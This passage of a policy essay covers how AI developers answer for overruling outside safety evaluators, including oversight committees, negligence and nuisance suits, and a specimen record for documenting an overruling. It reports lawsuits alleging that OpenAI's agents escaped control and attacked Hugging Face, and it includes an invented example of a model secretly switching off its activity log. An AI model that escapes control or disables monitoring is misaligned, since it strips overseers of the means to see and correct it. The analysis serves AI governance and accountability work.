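The OpenAI committee's power comes from the company's 2025 restructuring. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes concessions meant to make OpenAI prioritize safety. Under the terms agreed with California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. It is therefore the only body inside either company, apart from the board and management, that has nearly everything it needs to hold a decider to account. It is unclear whether the committee would use this power against a major launch.

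Charnock and colleagues leave open how serious a concern must be before it moves up a level. A vague threshold gives the evaluator a reason to wait and the developer a reason to say it is still working on the problem. A deadline would help. For example, an objection still unresolved five working days before a launch could go to the oversight body automatically, so nobody would have to risk seeming difficult by escalating it.

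Individual evaluators may also need to bypass their own employer, since an evaluation organisation that depends on a developer for access might prefer not to pursue a concern. The paper proposes that evaluators be free to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their employer.

### Liability after an ignored warning

No American law makes a developer liable simply because it rejected an evaluator's advice. But a warning can help prove that the developer knew about a danger, or that the danger was foreseeable.

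In negligence cases, American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm, a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In the earlier example with a 5% prior, an objection raises the chance that the model is unsafe to about 30%. Releasing it then has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, against 0.7 for holding it back, so the release looks negligent. With the 0.5% prior, the expected losses are about 0.4 for releasing and 0.96 for holding back, so the developer has a good defence even though it ignored the same advice from the same evaluator. A jury would see a written warning followed by an accident, without such precise numbers.

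The most prominent current case is California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and make it give up profits from practices he alleges were risky.

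The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, broke its own internal policies, and "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The difference between "ignored" and "missed" could matter, because a company that ignored a sign knew about it, while one that missed it may only have had poor monitoring. In a California nuisance case over lead paint, an appeal court upheld liability in 2017 because the manufacturers had promoted the paint while knowing it was hazardous.

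OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It has not yet had to answer the allegations at trial.

The suit is an imperfect test of what happens when a developer overrules an evaluator, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and there was no release to advise against. The complaint's opening allegations also rest on OpenAI's own knowledge and warnings. The state could still use outside work such as METR's Frontier Risk Report, which found a small rogue deployment plausible at OpenAI and three other companies in early 2026. Although this finding is a judgement of risk rather than a recommendation, it is relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen trouble.

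Florida's suit, filed in June 2026, bears more directly on who answers when advice is overruled. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" about ChatGPT. The ten counts include negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Suits against companies often name no individual decision-maker, but Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable.

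Directors may have to answer too. Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, shareholders can sue directors who consciously ignored red flags about a risk central to the business. Boeing's directors faced such a claim after two 737 MAX crashes, and it was settled for $237.5 million in 2021. If an evaluator's objection is taken to the board, the directors can't later deny knowing about it. But any money recovered in these suits goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

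Liability can make candour legally risky for developers. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length on the catastrophes that AI might cause, as proof that they know the risks. A cautious lawyer might tell a developer to stop writing such things down, or to stop asking evaluators for recommendations. Charnock and colleagues note a related worry that a court could compel disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a developer has shared them with evaluators.

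Failing to seek outside advice gives a developer only a partial defence, because the law also recognises constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over ChatGPT that alleges both actual and constructive knowledge of its dangers. A legislature could improve the incentives by treating a refusal to seek advice as evidence against the developer, and a careful record of why it rejected advice as evidence in its favour.

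### When a good report becomes a shield

A favourable evaluation can let a developer avoid answering for its own decision. The FDA has occasionally used its advisers this way. Daval and colleagues observe that it cites supportive votes in public statements to bolster its credibility, as it did when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children. Citing good advice is fine, but an agency that cites favourable votes and treats adverse ones as merely advisory gains credibility from the committee without accepting any constraint from it.

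In its response to the California suit, OpenAI mentioned that it had published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack. Publishing them counts in its favour as evidence of openness. But METR and Redwood Research only investigated how the agents had behaved once the attack was over, so their work can't show that OpenAI took reasonable care beforehand.

American law treats official approval in two ways. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval of a medical device blocks most injury claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not protect the manufacturer from a claim that the warning was inadequate. The second approach suits AI much better for now, because a private evaluator may have had ten days with the model and relied on the developer's own data. The developer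 may also have withheld a less favorable report from another evaluator.

As the earlier arithmetic showed, approval from an evaluator that shares the developer's blind spots is also almost no evidence of safety. A court should therefore give the report weight only for the version the evaluator tested and the dangers it tested for, and only if the developer discloses every other evaluation it commissioned.

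The evaluator is unlikely to answer for a mistaken approval either. Charnock and colleagues propose a contractual safe harbour, under which the developer promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. This is sensible because an evaluator that feared a lawsuit might soften its findings. The safe harbour would not stop injured members of the public from suing the evaluator, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff could hardly pay for the damage from a catastrophe. If the evaluator's approval also protected the developer from lawsuits, victims might have nobody to sue who could compensate them.

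### A specimen record of an overruling

A developer that overrules an evaluator's recommendation could record the decision on one page and publish it on release day. The developer, evaluator, people and model in this sample record are invented, and the numbers follow the earlier example with a 0.5% prior.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 4, snapshot of 22 February 2027, the version customers will use |
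| Recommendation, in the evaluator's words | Calder Institute, 26 February: "Do not release this version. It switched off its activity log in 6 of 200 long tasks and did not tell the user." |
| New evidence since then | None. We reproduced the result in 5 of 200 tasks. Calder already knew about the second log described below. |
| Our estimate that the model is unsafe | 0.5% on 23 February, before we saw the report; 4% after it |
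| How we weighed the advice | In trials, Calder objected to 16 of 20 models with planted dangers and 2 of 20 safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. |
| Release threshold | 9%, which the board set on 11 January |
| Decision and decider | Release on 3 March. Ingrid Solvang, chief executive, made the decision. |
| Reasons | A second log, which the model cannot reach, recorded everything in all 11 cases. We can therefore detect the behaviour and stop the task. |
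| What we cannot answer | We do not know why the model switches off the first log. |
| Disagreement among our staff | The safety team favoured release by 4 to 1. The dissenting member wanted to find the cause first. |
| Evaluator's reply | "The second log shows what the model did but does not prevent it. Our advice stands." |
| Who will review this decision | The board's safety committee, on 10 March, with Calder's unredacted report. It can suspend the model. |
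| What would reverse it | If the second log fails even once, we will withdraw the model within 24 hours. |
| If the committee rejects our reasons | We will withdraw the model, publish the committee's findings and pay for Calder to test the next version before its release. |
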